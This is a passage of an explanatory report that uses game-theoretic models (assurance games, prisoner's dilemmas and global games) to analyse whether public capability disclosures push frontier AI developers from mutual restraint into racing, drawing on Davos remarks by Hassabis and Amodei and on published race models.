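# Public capability disclosures and the risk of tipping AI developers into a race

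## Restraint, racing and what developers learn about each other

The few developers that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, compete for customers, investors and researchers. They follow one another's progress through capability disclosures, meaning any news of what a developer's models can do, including announcements, leaks, rumours, scores on standard tests (benchmarks) and safety warnings. A rival learns something about the state of the competition from such news. It also learns something about what the other developers now believe, since they have usually heard the same news.

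Those beliefs affect how fast a developer chooses to go. Racing means advancing capabilities as fast as possible, even with less testing or higher risk. Restraint means advancing more slowly than competition alone would favour, so that safety work can keep up. A developer might accept the competitive disadvantage of restraint if it expected its rivals to hold back too, but not if it expected them to race. News that changed those expectations could then move everyone from mutual restraint to mutual racing. This change is called tipping, and it could happen even if AI had become neither more lucrative nor more dangerous.

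### Two developers and one choice

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when tipping is possible. Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, and each must choose restraint or racing before seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented. They represent how good each outcome is for a developer, counting everything it cares about, including profit and the chance of a disaster. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

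| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is an outcome from which neither player would gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium here, because a developer that broke away would get 3 instead of 4. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a developer that slowed down alone would get 0 instead of 2. Both developers prefer mutual restraint, but the payoffs do not guarantee that they will reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes games of this shape as stag hunts, after a passage in Rousseau about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Another name is the assurance game, which is apt because neither developer has assurance about what the other will do.

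Restraint is the better choice for A only if A thinks the probability that B will restrain is more than 2/3. If *p* is that probability, restraint gives A an expected payoff of 4*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The payoff from restraint is higher only when 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be more than 2/3.

Suppose some news lowers A's estimate from 0.7 to 0.6. At 0.7, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. At 0.6, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. A therefore switches to racing, even though its aims haven't changed and it still thinks B is more likely than not to hold back.

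If A knew nothing about B and treated both of B's choices as equally likely, it would race, because 0.5 is below the threshold of 2/3. Game theorists call mutual racing the risk-dominant equilibrium in such a case. Silence between developers therefore favours racing in this example, and they need some positive reason to trust each other before they hold back.

The two developers' choices are also strategic complements, meaning that each action becomes more attractive to one developer as the other becomes more likely to take it. The advantage of restraint over racing is 3*p* − 2, which rises from −2 when B is sure to race to +1 when B is sure to restrain.

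### When racing pays whatever the rival does

Change one number. Let a lone racer get 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the developer that gets ahead can expect to stay ahead.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing now dominates restraint, meaning that it gives A more whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would get 4 if both restrained. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium of this game, which is called the prisoner's dilemma after a story of two prisoners in separate cells. Each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both keep quiet.

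Beliefs about B no longer change which choice is better. Racing is worth 2 + 3*p* and restraint 4*p*, so racing is ahead by 2 − *p*, which is at least 1 for every possible *p*. The choices are still strategic complements, because racing's advantage shrinks as B becomes more likely to restrain.

The two tables are points on a continuum. If a lone racer's payoff is *T* and the other payoffs stay the same, the trust that restraint requires is 2/(6 − *T*). That is 2/3 when *T* is 3, and 0.8 when *T* is 3.5. When *T* is 4, restraint requires complete certainty, and above 4 no amount of trust is enough. A developer whose trust in its rival stayed at 0.7 would therefore stop restraining itself if it came to value a solo lead at 3.5 instead of 3. So when a developer speeds up after a rival's announcement, an outsider can't tell from the acceleration alone whether the developer lost trust in the rival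 or came to value the lead more.

The two developers need not be alike, either. Suppose a lone lead is worth 5 to B and only 3 to A. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it expects 0 from restraint and 2 from racing, so it races too, though it would have restrained if B's payoffs were like its own. A developer with strong enough reasons to race can therefore lead another with no such reasons to race, provided the other knows about them.

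Which table fits the AI industry is a matter of dispute. *Against racing to AGI*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, takes up the claim that racing is dominant in order to reject it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma to those who favour racing, and argues that they overestimate the rewards and leave out how far one side's racing provokes the other's. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, let the answer depend on how far the technology has come. In their model two firms advance until they choose to stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and both face a common hazard, the probability per unit of time of a disaster that harms all developers. While the hazard is low relative to the profits from further progress, a firm prefers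 to continue whatever its rival does. Once the hazard is high enough, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops, and the problem becomes, in their words, "coordination, not competition". The same two companies could pass from one situation into the other without either changing its mind about anything except the danger. (Stopping for good is a more drastic step than restraint, which leaves a developer free to speed up again.)

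### What rivals can learn from a disclosure

Capability is the most obvious thing a disclosure can reveal. Rivals can learn from a benchmark score that something is possible and how far behind they are, but not how to do it. Developers can publicise results while keeping their methods to themselves, and there are signs that they do. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* listed a pullback in open research among the factors that had limited how quickly AI could scale. In terms of the tables, news of capability mostly bears on what a lead is worth and who is likely to win it. Such news could encourage a rival that is close behind to race, or convince one that is far behind that it cannot catch up.

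News about a developer's effort, such as that it has bought many chips or moved its safety staff onto product work, is direct evidence about *p*, the probability that the developer is exercising restraint. A strong benchmark score is weaker evidence, because it could come from reckless racing or from years of unhurried research. Rivals who treat every impressive result as proof of racing will underestimate how much restraint there is.

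Some disclosures warn of danger, which could encourage restraint. Suppose a warning persuades both developers that racing is more hazardous than they had thought, so that in the first table a lone racer's payoff falls from 3 to 2 and the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1. Restraint is then the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/3, half the level of trust needed before. But a developer can hardly warn that its model finds dangerous software flaws without revealing that it has such a model. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) builds a theory in which a warning reaches both defenders, who can reduce the harm, and competitors, who infer progress from it and decide whether to accelerate their own research.

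Finally, a developer can disclose restraint, for instance by announcing that it has delayed a model to test it further. If rivals believe the announcement, *p* rises. But a developer that intends to race also gains from being believed. In the first table, it gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if the rival races, so it has a reason to claim restraint falsely. Rivals therefore need a way to check such claims, which takes time.

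The effect of news depends on who else has heard it as well as on what it contains. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it. It is common knowledge if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who have each heard that their instructor will be late, and who may each think they alone have heard. When one of them says it aloud, they learn that the others know too, though nobody learns anything new about the instructor.

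Something similar could happen among developers. Suppose A and B have each heard a rumour that a third company is cutting its safety tests. Each might keep to its plans, assuming the other is still unworried. Then a newspaper prints the story. When A estimates whether B will hold back, it must now consider that B has read the story, may doubt A's restraint because of it, and will race if it puts the chance of A's restraint below 2/3. A may therefore race because of what it thinks B thinks, with no direct evidence that B has changed course. In practice, developers have imperfect information about one another and seldom reach common knowledge in the strict sense, but public news brings them much closer to it than private news does.

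None of this reasoning applies in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs like those in the second table, because each player can tell from its own payoffs alone that racing is better. Whether news can tip developers into a race therefore depends heavily on which game they are in.

### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

Some of the best-known evidence comes from Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who both spoke at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026.

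In an interview there, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. According to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, which printed the exchange, he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards.

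In the World Economic Forum's transcript of a joint session with Amodei, Hassabis said it might be good to have a "slightly slower pace", which would require some coordination. Amodei expected AI to surpass people at nearly everything within a few years at most, while Hassabis thought it might take five to ten. Amodei told him, "I prefer your timelines," but said he could not simply slow down to match them, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed and a deal binding both sides to go slower would be very difficult to enforce. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out.

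One line from the session has been misattributed to Amodei. When the moderator suggested that everyone should hope for AGI to take longer, the reply was "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* attributes this reply to Amodei, and Fudenberg and Koh repeat the attribution. The World Economic Forum's transcript, which speech-recognition software produced, attributes it to Hassabis, as does a separate transcript from the newsletter A Letter a Day. Amodei did support a joint slowdown, but less directly than those accounts suggest, by expressing a wish for more time and confidence about a deal with Hassabis.

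The statements alone don't quite settle whether developers are in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh take them to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did the same. Transformer, reporting the same remarks, described the executives as being in a prisoner's dilemma. In either game, a player prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing and would gladly sign an agreement that bound everyone. The difference appears when a player is sure the others will hold back and nothing binds it to do the same: it holds back in a coordination game and races in a prisoner's dilemma. Chang's question came close to this, but a developer could advocate a general pause and still break it to take the lead. Amodei's remarks contain evidence for both games. His insistence on enforcement where China is concerned sounds like he expects the other side to defect,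 while his confidence about Hassabis sounds like a coordination problem that two people who trust each other could solve.

Nonzero also objected immediately that a promise to pause if everyone else does is easy to make when nobody expects everyone else to. Still, the coordination reading is at least worth considering. Both men described the obstacle as the conduct of others, as one would expect in an assurance game, and the idea continued to draw support after Davos. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Hassabis proposed a body to test frontier models before release, and staff from several rival companies called for tools to "pace" AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

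### Four views of the effect of news

If this is even partly right, what developers hear about each other matters a good deal. There are four main answers to the question of whether capability disclosures move them from restraint to racing.

One view is that news about rivals encourages racing. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams that skimp on safety to finish first, and were surprised to find that the danger increased when teams knew more about one another. A second view is that openness makes restraint possible, because developers that can quickly see a rival stop have less reason to fear stopping themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, very slow detection can sustain a race that neither firm ever leaves. A third view is that news will change little because incentives decide whether developers race, and a developer for which racing is the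 dominant strategy will race whatever it hears. A fourth is that the effect depends on who is told. The same warning can help defenders prepare and spur competitors to catch up, so a confidential report and a public announcement may have quite different effects.

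## How a public signal can select racing: the global-games model

In the earlier example of tipping, some news lowered *p*, A's estimate of the probability that B would show restraint, from 0.7 to 0.6, and A switched to racing. The example didn't explain how a developer arrives at such an estimate. It can't do so by working through each side's expectations in turn, because B's choice depends on what B expects of A, which depends on what B thinks A expects of B, and so on without end.

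Global games let us solve for the whole chain at once. A global game is a coordination game whose payoffs each player observes only with noise. Van Damme and Carlsson introduced the idea in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), and economists have since used it to study bank runs and currency attacks, where people also act on guesses about what others will do. Morris and Shin surveyed the theory in *Global Games* (2000) and worked out what happens when some of the players' information is public.

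Nobody seems to have published a global game of AI developers, so the application here is an illustration, and the numbers below don't measure anything about real companies. Existing models of AI races mostly leave out how developers form beliefs about each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two players in a one-shot competition for superintelligence and leaves the effect of information about the other side's beliefs to future work. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) reviewed earlier models and found that signals were "not entirely absent". One of those models, by Stafford and Trager, treats shared knowledge as an amount of information about the technology, which is different from what developers infer about each other's intentions.

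### One number in place of the payoff table

Let *p* again be the probability that the rival restrains. In the first payoff table, the gain from racing is 2 − 3*p*. Dividing all the payoffs by 3 changes nobody's choice and turns this into 2/3 − *p*. Now replace 2/3 with a number that can vary, θ (theta):

gain from racing = θ − *p*

A developer races if the gain is positive and restrains if it is negative. θ is therefore the level of trust a developer needs in order to restrain. It rises when a solo lead becomes more valuable and falls when racing becomes more dangerous. In the background section's cases, θ is 2/3 in the first table, 0.8 when a lone racer gets 3.5, 1/3 after the safety warning, and 2 in the prisoner's dilemma.

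If both developers knew θ exactly, racing would be dominant when θ is above 1, since *p* can't exceed 1, and restraint would be dominant when θ is below 0. When θ is between 0 and 1, each developer would want to do whatever the other does, so mutual racing and mutual restraint would both be equilibria.

Morris and Shin's example uses investors instead of developers. An investor gains from investing only if others invest too, and everyone is better off when everyone invests. Here the corresponding action is racing, and mutual racing is the outcome both developers would rather avoid. The mathematics still applies because a player's best choice depends only on the gain from one action over the other. If A receives a benefit whenever B restrains, regardless of what A does, that benefit makes A better off but doesn't change A's best choice.

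In reality developers don't know θ, which depends on how much a lead would be worth and how likely racing is to end in disaster. Each developer has its own evidence about both, such as the behaviour of models it hasn't released. So let θ be the same for both developers, and let each receive a private signal *x*, equal to θ plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed. For now there is no other information, so a developer's best estimate of θ is its signal.

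### What happens with private signals alone

In this example, the errors in the developers' signals have a standard deviation of 0.1. Whatever it expects its rival to do, a developer will restrain itself if its signal is below 0 and race if its signal is above 1. Each developer knows this about the other.

A developer with a signal of 0.1 would race if it were sure that its rival would too, for a gain of 0.1. But it can't be sure, because its rival's signal could be higher or lower than its own, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 (larger than 0.1 because both signals contain errors). There is a 24% chance that the rival's signal is below 0, in which case the rival will certainly restrain. The gain from racing is therefore at most 0.10 − 0.24, which is negative, so the developer restrains.

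The same argument covers every signal up to about 0.15. Each developer can work this out, and so knows that a rival with a signal below 0.15 will restrain. This makes racing less attractive for a developer slightly above 0.15, and the region of certain restraint grows to 0.25, then 0.31, then 0.36. From the other end, the region of certain racing grows downwards from 1 to 0.85, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.64. Game theorists call this procedure the iterated elimination of dominated strategies. The two regions grow until they meet at 1/2, and the only strategy left is to race if the signal is above 1/2 and restrain if it is below.

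Why 1/2? If the rival races only when its signal is above some cutoff *k*, a developer with signal *x* is indifferent between racing and restraint when

*x* = Φ((*k* − *x*)/(σ√2))

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *z*. The right-hand side is the probability that the rival restrains. For both developers to use the same cutoff, *x* must equal *k*. The right-hand side is then Φ(0), which is 1/2. Intuitively, a developer right at the cutoff has no idea whether its rival's signal is higher or lower than its own, so it should treat the rival's choice as the toss of a coin.

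The cutoff doesn't depend on σ, as long as σ isn't zero. In the first payoff table, where θ is 2/3, each developer has a 95% chance of seeing a signal above 1/2, and therefore racing, when σ is 0.1. Smaller errors make racing even more likely. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium when both developers know the payoffs, but a tiny amount of private noise eliminates it. Morris and Shin remark that a "grain of doubt" about the other side has large consequences here, and they mention that van Damme linked this to Thomas Schelling's analysis of surprise attacks.

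The doubt can be very small indeed. Reduce the standard deviation of the errors to 0.02, and let both developers receive a signal of 0.6. Each is now at least 99% sure that θ is below 0.8. Each is also at least 99% sure that the other is that sure, and at least 99% sure that the other is at least 99% sure of this too. If θ = 0.6 were common knowledge, they could settle on mutual restraint. They race anyway, because the certainty gives out somewhere further along the chain. (This is the mirror image of an example of Morris and Shin's, in which two investors with encouraging signals both fail to invest.)

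Developers don't have to think through all these layers to behave this way. Morris and Shin point out that a developer reaches the same answer if it simply estimates θ, treats its rival as equally likely to race or restrain, and chooses its best response. This is the risk-dominant choice from the background section. In that section's examples, mutual restraint is better for both developers at any θ between 1/2 and 1, yet both race in the model throughout that range. A warning that lowered θ from 2/3 to 1/3 would move them to restraint.

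### Adding news that everyone hears

Now suppose that both developers also see a public signal *y* about θ, such as a widely reported test result. Let its precision be *P* and the precision of each private signal be *Q*. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so a standard deviation of 1 is a precision of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 is a precision of 4.) A developer's best estimate of θ is then an average of the two signals, weighted by their precision:

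estimate = (*Py* + *Qx*)/(*P* + *Q*)

As before, we look for a cutoff *c* such that each developer races when its estimate is above *c*. We then need to find the probability that a developer whose estimate is exactly *c* assigns to its rival restraining.

The rival has seen the same *y*. Its estimate is below *c* if its private signal is below *c* + (*P*/*Q*)(*c* − *y*), which follows from rearranging the formula for the estimate. The developer at the cutoff expects that private signal to be centred on *c*. It is uncertain about θ, with variance 1/(*P* + *Q*), and about the rival's error, with variance 1/*Q*. Adding the variances and converting to a standard normal variable gives a probability of Φ(√γ(*c* − *y*)) that the rival restrains, where

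γ = *P*²(*P* + *Q*)/(*Q*(*P* + 2*Q*))

At the cutoff the gain from racing is zero, so *c* must equal the probability that the rival restrains:

*c* = Φ(√γ(*c* − *y*))

γ measures how well the public signal lets a developer predict its rival. When it is near zero, the equation gives *c* = 1/2 again.

Suppose *P* and *Q* are both 1, which makes γ 2/3. If *y* is 0.5, the cutoff on the estimate is 0.5, and a developer needs a private signal of 0.5 to race. Now suppose *y* is 0.6. If developers used the news only to revise their estimates of θ, the cutoff on the estimate would stay at 0.5 and a private signal of 0.40 would be enough, since the average of 0.6 and 0.4 is 0.5. In equilibrium, however, the cutoff on the estimate also falls, to about 0.45, so a private signal of 0.30 is enough.

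Half of the fall from 0.50 to 0.30 comes from what the developer has learned about θ. The other half comes from what it has learned about its rival, which has seen the same discouraging news and is therefore more likely to race. The rival reasons the same way about the developer, which makes racing even more likely. Morris and Shin call the ratio of the total effect to the effect of learning about θ alone the publicity multiplier, which is about 2 here.

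The change in behaviour is modest at these levels of noise. If the true θ is 0.4 and the news is misleading, each developer has a 46% chance of racing when *y* is 0.5. When *y* is 0.6, the chance is 54%, compared with 50% if developers ignored the news's effect on each other. The news doesn't tip developers who had strong private evidence for restraint into racing.

Some evidence from outside AI suggests that people do respond to publicity in this way. Morris and Shin cite Michael Chwe's study of television advertising during the Super Bowl. The price per viewer was exceptionally high, and the advertisers who paid it sold products that people want partly because others have them, such as computers and beer. Battery sellers had less reason to pay extra for an audience whose members all knew that the others were watching. Morris and Shin also suggest that markets' apparent overreactions to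 central bank announcements may be rational for the same reason. These examples are consistent with the model but don't test its cutoffs, which requires laboratory experiments.

### When two outcomes become possible again

With only private signals, the model has a single equilibrium. More precise public information can make both mutual racing and mutual restraint equilibria again.

The number of cutoffs that solve *c* = Φ(√γ(*c* − *y*)) depends on γ and *y*. Plotted against *c*, the left side is a straight line with a slope of 1, and the right side is an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than √(γ/2π). If γ is at most 2π, or about 6.28, the curve is never steeper than the line, so they cross once and there is only one cutoff, whatever *y* is. If γ is larger, they can cross three times for some values of *y*. With *Q* held at 1, γ passes 2π when *P* reaches about 2.8.

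The table shows how the effect of publicity grows on the way there. The multiplier applies to small changes in news around *y* = 0.5, with *Q* = 1.

| Public precision *P* | γ | Publicity multiplier | Equilibria at *y* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.5 | One |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.0 | One |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.4 | One |
| 2.5 | 4.9 | 11 | One |
| 4 | 13.3 | Not defined | Three |

At *P* = 4 and *y* = 0.5, one equilibrium has a cutoff of about 0.05 and another has a cutoff of about 0.95. An outsider who saw only the public signal would expect each developer to race with a probability of 98% in the first and 2% in the second. The technology and the news are the same in both, but the outcomes differ because each developer does what it is almost sure its rival will do. The third equilibrium, with a cutoff of 0.5, is unstable. If a developer thought its rival's cutoff was slightly higher than 0.5,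 its own best cutoff would be higher still, and both cutoffs would move towards 0.95.

Private evidence prevents this when it is precise enough, because a developer that relies on evidence its rival hasn't seen is hard for the rival to predict. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2024) restates the condition as a minimum private precision for each level of public precision. By that formula, the minimum is about 1.9 for a public precision of 4, about 10.5 for 10, and about 38 for 20. It eventually grows with the square of public precision, so if better testing improved public and private information at the same rate, private precision would eventually fall below the minimum. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (Kuhle, 2013) reports that Hellwig (2002) also found that more precise public signals produce multiple equilibria.

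When public news is precise, a small change in *y* can move developers from almost all restraining to almost all racing. At *P* = 4, both outcomes are possible only when *y* is between about 0.43 and 0.57. There is only one equilibrium at *y* = 0.42, where each developer has a less than 1% chance of racing, and only one at *y* = 0.58, where the chance is over 99%. If developers kept restraining for as long as that was an equilibrium, they would do so as *y* rose gradually from 0.42 to about 0.57, and then nearly all would switch to racing at once. That persistence is an assumption, because the model has no history. But the model does imply that restraint couldn't last once *y* was above about 0.57.

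The return of two outcomes can help restraint. In the first payoff table θ is 2/3, and precise private signals alone lead both developers to race. A sufficiently precise public signal of 2/3 makes mutual restraint possible again. With *Q* at 1, this requires a *P* of about 6 or more; below that, racing is the only equilibrium. So in this example moderately precise public information pushes developers towards racing, while very precise public information allows restraint but does not guarantee it.

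### Benchmark scores and leaks

A published benchmark score can change *y*, and it also raises *P*, because the precisions of independent signals add up. Even a score that surprises nobody can therefore matter by raising *P*. If *P* is 2 and *y* is 0.5, there is one equilibrium. If another published result also points to 0.5, with a precision of 2, *y* stays the same but *P* rises to 4, and mutual racing and mutual restraint are now both self-fulfilling.

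A given score can raise or lower *y*, depending on whether it does more to make a lead look valuable or to make racing look dangerous. The global-games model can't determine which effect is larger.

Leaks are different from public disclosures because only some developers learn from them. Suppose *P* = *Q* = 1 and *y* = 0.5, so that each developer needs a private signal of at least 0.5 to race. A third company's test then indicates a θ of 0.6, with a precision of 1. If the result leaks to B without A knowing, A's threshold stays at 0.5 and B's falls to 0.40. This drop of 0.10 is exactly the informational effect, since B has no reason to think that A has changed its plans. If the third company publishes the result instead, the threshold falls to about 0.08 for both developers, so the test affects B more than four times as much when A has seen the result too.

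If A suspects a leak, A has to guess what B knows, and a rule based only on A's estimate of θ is not enough. *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (2015) shows that when players receive noisy versions of one another's signals, the simple cutoff rule is no longer an equilibrium, although more general versions of it can be.

*Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2018) studies a variation on a game by Ariel Rubinstein in which two players each choose between a safe action and a cooperative one. The cooperative action is beneficial only if conditions are right and both players take it. When conditions are right, one player finds out and sends the other a message, the other confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. However many messages get through, the players may still never cooperate, because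 neither can rule out that the last one was lost. Grafenhofer and Kuhle then let each player see, with a small chance of error, how many messages the other has received. If these observations are accurate enough, there are also equilibria in which the players cooperate. In the best of them, one player acts mainly on its own messages and the other acts mainly on its observation of how many the first has received.

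For developers, restraint corresponds to the cooperative action, since a developer that restrains itself alone ends up much worse off. Accurate private knowledge of what a rival has seen could therefore make mutual restraint possible, even if nothing becomes public. Mutual restraint still wouldn't be certain, because there is also an equilibrium in which both developers always choose the safe action, which here is racing.

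Developers may also not know how reliable a rumour is. Ui studied players who are unsure how precise their private signals are and judge each action by its worst plausible outcome. This uncertainty makes them more inclined to choose an action with a constant payoff, an effect that low precision alone doesn't have. Neither action in the first table has a constant payoff, but racing comes closer, with a payoff of 3 or 2 compared with 4 or 0 for restraint. If the result extends to such cases, rumours of unknown reliability would favour racing even when the same information from a source of known reliability would not. This is a guess, because the theorem doesn't cover these cases.

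Developers also choose which information to collect. Hellwig and Veldkamp, in *Knowing What Others Know*, show that players who want to do what others do also want to know what others know. A developer in a coordination game would have reason to follow a benchmark simply because its rivals follow it. If every developer did this, their beliefs would become more alike, which could also bring back multiple equilibria.

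### When developers can see what their rivals are doing

So far the public signal has been about θ. But developers also partly observe one another's behaviour, such as buying chips, building data centres and hiring researchers. This behaviour reflects each developer's private evidence, because a developer that has seen signs of a valuable lead will order more chips.

Sufficiently precise private evidence keeps the outcome unique when the precision of the public signal is fixed, but it may not when the public signal draws on that evidence. *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2004) models many people who each decide whether to attack a currency or a bank, where the attack works only if enough of them join. In one version, people first trade a financial asset whose price everyone can see. When their private information improves, they trade on it more aggressively, so the price reveals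 more. In the main version, the precision of this public information rises fast enough to overtake that of private information, so multiple equilibria are certain once private information is good enough.

In another version, everyone sees a noisy public measure of how many people are attacking. If the error in that measure has a standard deviation of 1, multiple equilibria return when the standard deviation of private errors falls below about 0.4. They return in much the same way when some people move late, after seeing a noisy report of what the early movers did, provided that enough people move late. Even where a single equilibrium remains, less noise can make the outcome more sensitive to errors in the public signal.

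Angeletos and Werning also describe a different kind of asset market, where the price becomes informative more slowly and very precise private information does produce a single outcome. It is hard to say which case is closer to AI development. Chip orders probably track a developer's private views fairly well, but they become public late, and a developer may buy chips to serve customers rather than to train models.

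Signals about behaviour need not be public to have this effect. In *Observing Actions in Global Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2021), each person gets a separate, private look at how many others are queueing outside a bank before it opens. If these looks are precise enough, a run can sustain itself, because people who see a longer queue join it and make it longer. People can still leave the queue, which distinguishes this model from those in which late movers watch early movers who can no longer change their minds. In those models, watching the early movers amounts to getting another signal about θ, which leads to a single equilibrium if it is private and precise.

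The difference could matter to developers. Rivals can learn from a finished training run what its owner believed when the run began. A planned run that its owner could still cancel is more like a place in the queue, and developers that watch each other's plans closely may be able to sustain either racing or restraint.

### Disagreement and transparency

The number of equilibria can depend on how much people's starting beliefs about θ differ, as well as on how precise their information is. Kuhle gave people different starting beliefs and let everyone know how these beliefs were distributed. If their standard deviation is more than about 0.4, there is only one equilibrium, however precise the public information is. Strong open disagreement leaves few people with beliefs in the middle, who could choose either action.

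Kuhle's result that disagreement makes tipping less likely is about a large population with a smooth range of opinions. The leading developers disagree in public about how soon AI will surpass people and how dangerous it will be, but two or three developers don't form such a range, and a single one with moderate views could determine whether the group tips into a race.

Transparency can also make the bad outcome less likely, in addition to making it possible to escape. Heinemann and Illing (2000) extended the currency-attack model and showed that more transparent government policy reduces the likelihood of an attack when errors are spread evenly over a fixed interval. Their result concerns information about the government that speculators might attack, not about the speculators' own progress, but it is still a reason not to treat the publicity multiplier as a general argument for secrecy.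 The multiplier amplifies public signals both above and below 1/2, and a signal below 1/2 promotes restraint.

### Several developers, or unequal ones

If the gain from racing depends on the share of rivals that restrain, Morris and Shin get the same basic cutoff of 1/2 for any number of players. But restraint may be worthwhile only if every developer restrains, since a single racer could take the lead or cause the disaster that the others were trying to prevent.

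In that case the gain from racing is θ minus the probability that all the rivals restrain. With *N* similar developers, a developer whose signal is at the cutoff is equally likely to hold any rank among the *N* signals. All its rivals restrain only if its signal is the highest, which has probability 1/*N*. The cutoff is therefore 1/2 for two developers, 1/3 for three and 1/5 for five. A warning that lowered θ from 2/3 to 0.3 would be enough for three developers to restrain, but four would still race.

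Developers also differ in what they stand to gain. Let θ be 1/3 for A, which takes a recent warning seriously, and 0.8 for B, which puts a high value on leading alone. For two players with two actions, van Damme and Carlsson proved that small private noise still selects the risk-dominant equilibrium when the payoffs are unequal. In this game, that equilibrium is mutual racing if the two values of θ add up to more than 1. Here the sum is 1.13, so both race, even though A would restrain if B's θ were also 1/3. Unlike the developer in the earlier example, which races whatever happens, B would restrain if it were confident enough that A would too.

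The prediction is less reliable for larger groups of unequal players. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that a single equilibrium still survives as private noise vanishes, but which one survives can depend on the details of the noise. Morris and Shin describe a currency model with one large speculator and many small ones, where the outcome depends on how well informed the large one is compared with the rest. An industry with a few leading companies and some smaller followers is fairly similar. To predict its behaviour from a global game, one would need to know which companies are better informed, and developers try to keep that from each other.

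### When racing and restraint are not complements

All of this assumes that racing becomes more attractive as the rival becomes more likely to race, which isn't obviously true of AI. A developer far behind a racing rival may decide that it can't win and might as well be careful. One that fears a disaster may conclude that a second racer would add to the danger and gain little. Yet the same developer might be tempted to race if its rival held back. It would then have less reason to race when its rival raced, and the elimination argument would fail. Morris and Shin note that the result can survive some failures of this assumption, called strategic complementarity, but if it fails right at the cutoff, the simple cutoff rule isn't an equilibrium for some kinds of noise.

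Some recent models of AI races have the required structure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies compete for a prize, and unsafe development is faster but carries a risk of a setback that wipes out the winner's earnings. When each company chooses either safe or unsafe development for the whole race, unsafe development by both is the only equilibrium if the maximum risk of a setback is below 0.515, and safe development by both is the only one if it is above 0.921. Between those values, both are equilibria, as they are for θ between 0 and 1.

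The coin-toss rule predicts what companies will do in the middle range. A safe company earns 59 against a safe rival and 5.4 against an unsafe one, or 32.2 on average. An unsafe company that avoids a setback earns 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one, or 94.8 on average. Once the risk of a setback is included, safe and unsafe development have equal expected payoffs when that risk is about 0.66. So if each company had its own slightly noisy estimate of the risk, both would develop unsafely at any risk up to about 0.66, even though it is already an equilibrium for both to develop safely from 0.515 upwards.

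The effect of a public signal depends on how far ahead the companies look. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar race with repeated rounds, in which unsafe development earns more within each round whatever the rival does. Its only drawback is the risk of a setback at the end, which accumulates over the rounds. A company that considered only the current round would be like a developer with θ above 1. It would race whatever it heard about its rival, and a public signal could change that only by making the company take the later risk into account.

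## The view that capability news makes racing more likely

The global-games model doesn't determine whether a given disclosure makes racing more or less likely. Those who think that capability news usually promotes racing have a simpler argument, which works even if developers are not in a coordination game. Skipping safety work makes a developer's own model more likely to cause a disaster, so it is worth doing only if it might change who wins. A developer that knows little about its rivals can't tell whether it would. If developers learn that one of them is three months ahead of a rival, the leader knows that it could lose its lead by spending three months on testing, and the rival knows that it could take the lead by skipping three months of testing.

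### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong and colleagues modeled this argument mathematically in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ (mu), and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

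µ represents how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Giving up all safety adds 1 to a team's score. That is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, and not much if they range from 0 to 10.

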